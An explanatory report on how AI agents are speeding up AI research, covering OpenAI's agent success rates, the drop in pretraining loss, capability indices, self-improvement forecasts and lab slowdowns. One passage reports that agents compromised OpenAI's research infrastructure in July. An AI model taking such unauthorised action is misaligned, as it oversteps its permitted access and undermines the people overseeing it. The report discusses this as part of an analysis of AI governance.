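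The table shows how much success varies by type of work. It combines OpenAI's figures with others that TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) took from the same report. Some categories may overlap.

| Type of task | Success rate |
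| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% |

A tuning trial involves launching a run, monitoring it and analysing the result. If the success rates for these steps (35%, 79% and 58%) were independent, an agent would complete all three about 16% of the time. The real figure could be quite different, but launching is clearly the weakest step. In autoresearch and the Hugging Face experiment, people had already built a simple way to start each run, so those agents avoided much of this difficulty. TechRadar also reports that OpenAI's agents still struggle to plan experiments. In tuning, a Gaussian process already does well at choosing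 the next trial.

OpenAI also tracks the number of experiments per active experimenter, which rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Trials that need less compute or less work could explain the rise, but so could OpenAI's supply of chips, which grew considerably over the same period. Without knowing the compute used per experiment, readers cannot tell from the count whether researchers learned more from each GPU-hour.

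People still supply most of the ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher's idea worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. This is close to what a tuning agent does, although it is unclear from the example whether Codex suggested changing a setting or the method itself.

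#### What researchers think the agents are worth

OpenAI asked its researchers, in separate questions, how much of their team's compute and how much of its staff they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of the compute and 40% of the staff. The answers imply that losing 30% of the compute would hurt a team about as much as losing 40% of its staff, so these researchers regard compute as at least as scarce as labour.

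Surveys like this are weak evidence of speed. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed. METR's own cost study cites self-reported productivity gains of about fourfold at Anthropic and about twofold in a METR survey, and notes that both sources advise caution. Anthropic also reported that one of its models, Mythos, had increased the amount of code its staff merged eightfold, but researchers may still wait just as long for training runs to finish.

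### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a more direct measure of results. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives the log-perplexity, or validation loss, of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on code from the company's own software, before any later training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki reports that a model scoring about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 40% to 47%.

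Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these scores for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines, leaving out an internal OpenAI model, and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range is roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

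The ratio is high partly because the earlier slope was low. The AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years before. In those years OpenAI improved its models mainly through reasoning and other training after pretraining. A lab that returns to pretraining after a long pause will show a sharp break in its loss curve even if its research has not sped up.

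Mowshowitz also mentions a worry that the scores might not account for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. Its larger vocabulary raises the loss per token, so uncorrected scores would have hidden some progress before 2026 and exaggerated the break, though the tokenizer change could not have caused the fall in 2026.

#### How much compute the fall represents

The table gives a rough estimate of how much more effective compute a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 requires, which any explanation of the fall has to account for. It also shows how far two of the earlier compute-efficiency gains would lower a loss of 0.91. The calculation assumes, as before, that the removable part of the loss falls in proportion to C^−0.154, where C is compute. Pachocki notes that nobody knows the floor, the loss that even a perfect model would have on this code, so the table uses three possible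 values for it.

| Assumed floor | Compute for 0.91 to 0.76 | Fall from a 1.12-fold gain | Fall from a 3.05-fold gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 4.7× | 0.012 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 9.6× | 0.009 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 73× | 0.005 | 0.05 |

The exponent comes from ordinary text and may differ for code. Even so, a gain like autoresearch's would explain less than a tenth of the fall. A gain like Olmix's could explain a third to three quarters of it, but only if OpenAI's earlier mixture had been as poor as an untuned one, which is unlikely. Ordinary tuning of a good recipe therefore has too small an effect to be the main cause.

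#### Compute, algorithms or data

*Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports an estimate that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 A100 chips and 90 to 100 days. H100s are about three times as powerful, so a run with ten times the compute would need about 83,000 of them for the same period. OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, which could have been enough for such a run. GPT-5 nevertheless used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, because chips were scarce and there were cheaper ways to improve a model. Researchers at Epoch AI expected the earlier growth in training compute to resume with GPT-6.

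Better algorithms could also be enough. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the small AI company matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about one fiftieth of the compute. So gains of the necessary size exist. But Magic measured its gain against open models, and OpenAI may have been using some of the same improvements for years.

Changes in the data could lower this loss without making a model better in general, because the test is all code. In the earlier example with three domains, an equal split gave a lower coding loss than the best mixture but a higher average loss. A developer that wanted better coding agents would have good reason to add code to the mixture, and the model's loss on a codebase would then fall more than its loss on other text.

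OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar but more detailed account, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problems, applied the research that had built up, and used chips it had already acquired. A company can do this only once. If the problems included settings that worked on small models and failed on large ones, as in the HyperP comparison, tuning would deserve more of the credit, but OpenAI's post does not describe the problems.

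One loss per model is not enough to separate these explanations. If OpenAI also published the compute for each run, a scaling law could estimate how much of the fall in loss came from scale, and the rest would be due to the recipe. Dividing that remainder between tuning and new algorithms would require training models with the old recipe, the old recipe with newly tuned settings, and the new recipe, all with the same compute. That would be expensive for very large models, but smaller versions would give a partial answer.

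### Capability scores tell a different story

The sevenfold acceleration in pretraining has so far not shown up in what models can do. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index has a break in its trend at the point where pretraining accelerated. iXBT reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of the Epoch index. That is only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the frontier since late 2024.

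METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the pretraining loss hardly moves, as happened between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and stressed that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years.

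At Anthropic, the acceleration is clearer in model capabilities. METR investigated the company from the inside and concluded that its models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that about 80% of the acceleration could come from the use of AI in research. If so, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

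Reinforcement learning is a rival explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this was really an acceleration at OpenAI, and that Anthropic had a similar one about a year later. Each roughly doubled the company's rate of progress. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused the first acceleration, so reinforcement learning may have caused the second as well.

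METR's access to internal evidence is a reason to take its attribution seriously, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. Mowshowitz reports METR's conclusion that nothing it observed would stop a further acceleration. Readers cannot check how much spare experimental compute Anthropic has, or whether its agents have made experiments more informative. Those facts would show whether the growth model's condition for a self-sustaining loop is close to being met.

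### Forecasts and their premises

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. His forecast does not cover how fast that research would go. AI systems could plan and run every experiment and still have to wait for chips, so the forecast could come true even if experiments stay as expensive as they are now.

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached an earlier goal, a "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 target is a plan rather than a probability estimate, and it also concerns the agent's abilities, not the pace of research. OpenAI is cautious about how much that pace will increase. It says compute limits progress and may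 matter more as other limits disappear. In that case, a method that needs fewer trials would become more valuable.

Pachocki's forecast is the most relevant to tuning. He thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027, because AI recently produced one in mathematics and because deep learning researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. He accepts that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. A proof checker can often confirm a mathematical idea within hours, while a pretraining idea has to hold up in training runs at several sizes. The comparison with mathematics would be stronger if small experiments took less compute and were more reliable.

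He also expects new capabilities to emerge at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. On the trend since February, the loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in five to six months. On the earlier trend, it would take about three to three and a half years. The date depends almost entirely on whether the recent acceleration continues. If the acceleration came from a backlog of ideas and chips, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used them up.

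Mowshowitz, extrapolating from METR's findings at Anthropic, writes that full recursive self-improvement (AI developing its own successors without people) may be less than a year away, though he lists bottlenecks and mistaken estimates among the reasons this forecast could be wrong. He puts current progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In that group's later model, coding labour and compute together determine how many experiments a laboratory can run, and "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how much it learns from each. A faster search method would count as better taste in this model and bring the predicted dates forward a little, but taste that improves with every new AI system would have a much larger effect.

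#### The sceptics

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such forecasts rest on the wrong data. He compares projections of how long a task AI can complete with records of real work at OpenAI and Google. On benchmarks, where a program can check the answer, the length has grown extremely fast. At OpenAI, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's benchmark predicted. The 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks fits his argument, since it implies that the tasks agents working alone complete half the time are only about two or three hours long.

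This gap weakens forecasts that treat benchmark results as a direct measure of research ability. It matters less for tuning, because a program can score each trial, as on a benchmark. Agents could therefore automate much of tuning well before they can automate the parts of research that are harder to score.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes a test of those less measurable parts. Researchers gave agents the questions behind two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of computing and model use, and six days. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' two write-ups and rejected both. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. When their own reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of trying something else.

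Both agents finished with hours left and more than half of their model-use budget unspent, so experiments that used fewer resources would hardly have helped them. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But the agents failed for lack of good judgement, which a search algorithm does not provide.

#### Why new data may not settle the argument

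In January 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published *When AI Builds AI*, a report based on a workshop with experts. It traces much of this dispute to different assumptions about how AI research works. People who think that a few tasks will always need humans, or that compute limits everything, expect rapid automation to hit a barrier, while those who think AI will find ways around each barrier expect it to lead to explosive progress. Both groups expect agents to complete more and more tasks early on, so figures like OpenAI's cannot be used to tell which group is right.

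CSET therefore favours better indicators from inside the companies, where most of the relevant evidence is. For the argument about experiments, useful indicators would be the compute used per accepted improvement, the share of research compute used for tuning, and how often results from small models hold for large ones. A steady fall in the compute needed to find an improvement of a given size would support the faster forecasts. A rising number of experiments with no change in the compute per improvement would suggest that chips were still the limit. OpenAI wants laboratories to be required to report signs of recursive self-improvement, but its own reports so far contain none of these three measures.

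### How developers have begun to manage the loop

Some developers have also begun to restrict how they use new models in research. In September 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Pachocki had called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules. Pachocki's November post proposes common limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to go below a given loss until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

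A limit on loss accounts for better tuning, which a limit on training compute misses. If tuning lets a laboratory reach the same loss with a third of the compute, it could stay within a compute limit but would still reach the loss limit. The weakness of a loss limit, as Kaplan points out, is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Comparing losses between companies is also difficult, but possible. Mowshowitz notes that Microsoft, which uses OpenAI's tokenizer, tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's code with permission and got a loss of 0.819, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's.

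When OpenAI restricted its Astra model, researchers shifted most of the freed compute to other experiments. In July, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 7 it limited Astra to more secure systems because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, in the workloads OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall, so total use dropped by only about 2%.

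Anthropic's restraints also leave room for tuning. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, while smaller-scale research continued. Small-scale research includes most tuning, so the delayed run may start with a better recipe than it would have without the delay. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

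Amodei also announced a trial rule aimed at the loop itself, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Its researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, so the amount of work they lose depends on how much the new model would speed them up. They would lose about a day and a half of work at the old pace if the new model would make research 10% faster, and 14 days if it would double the speed.
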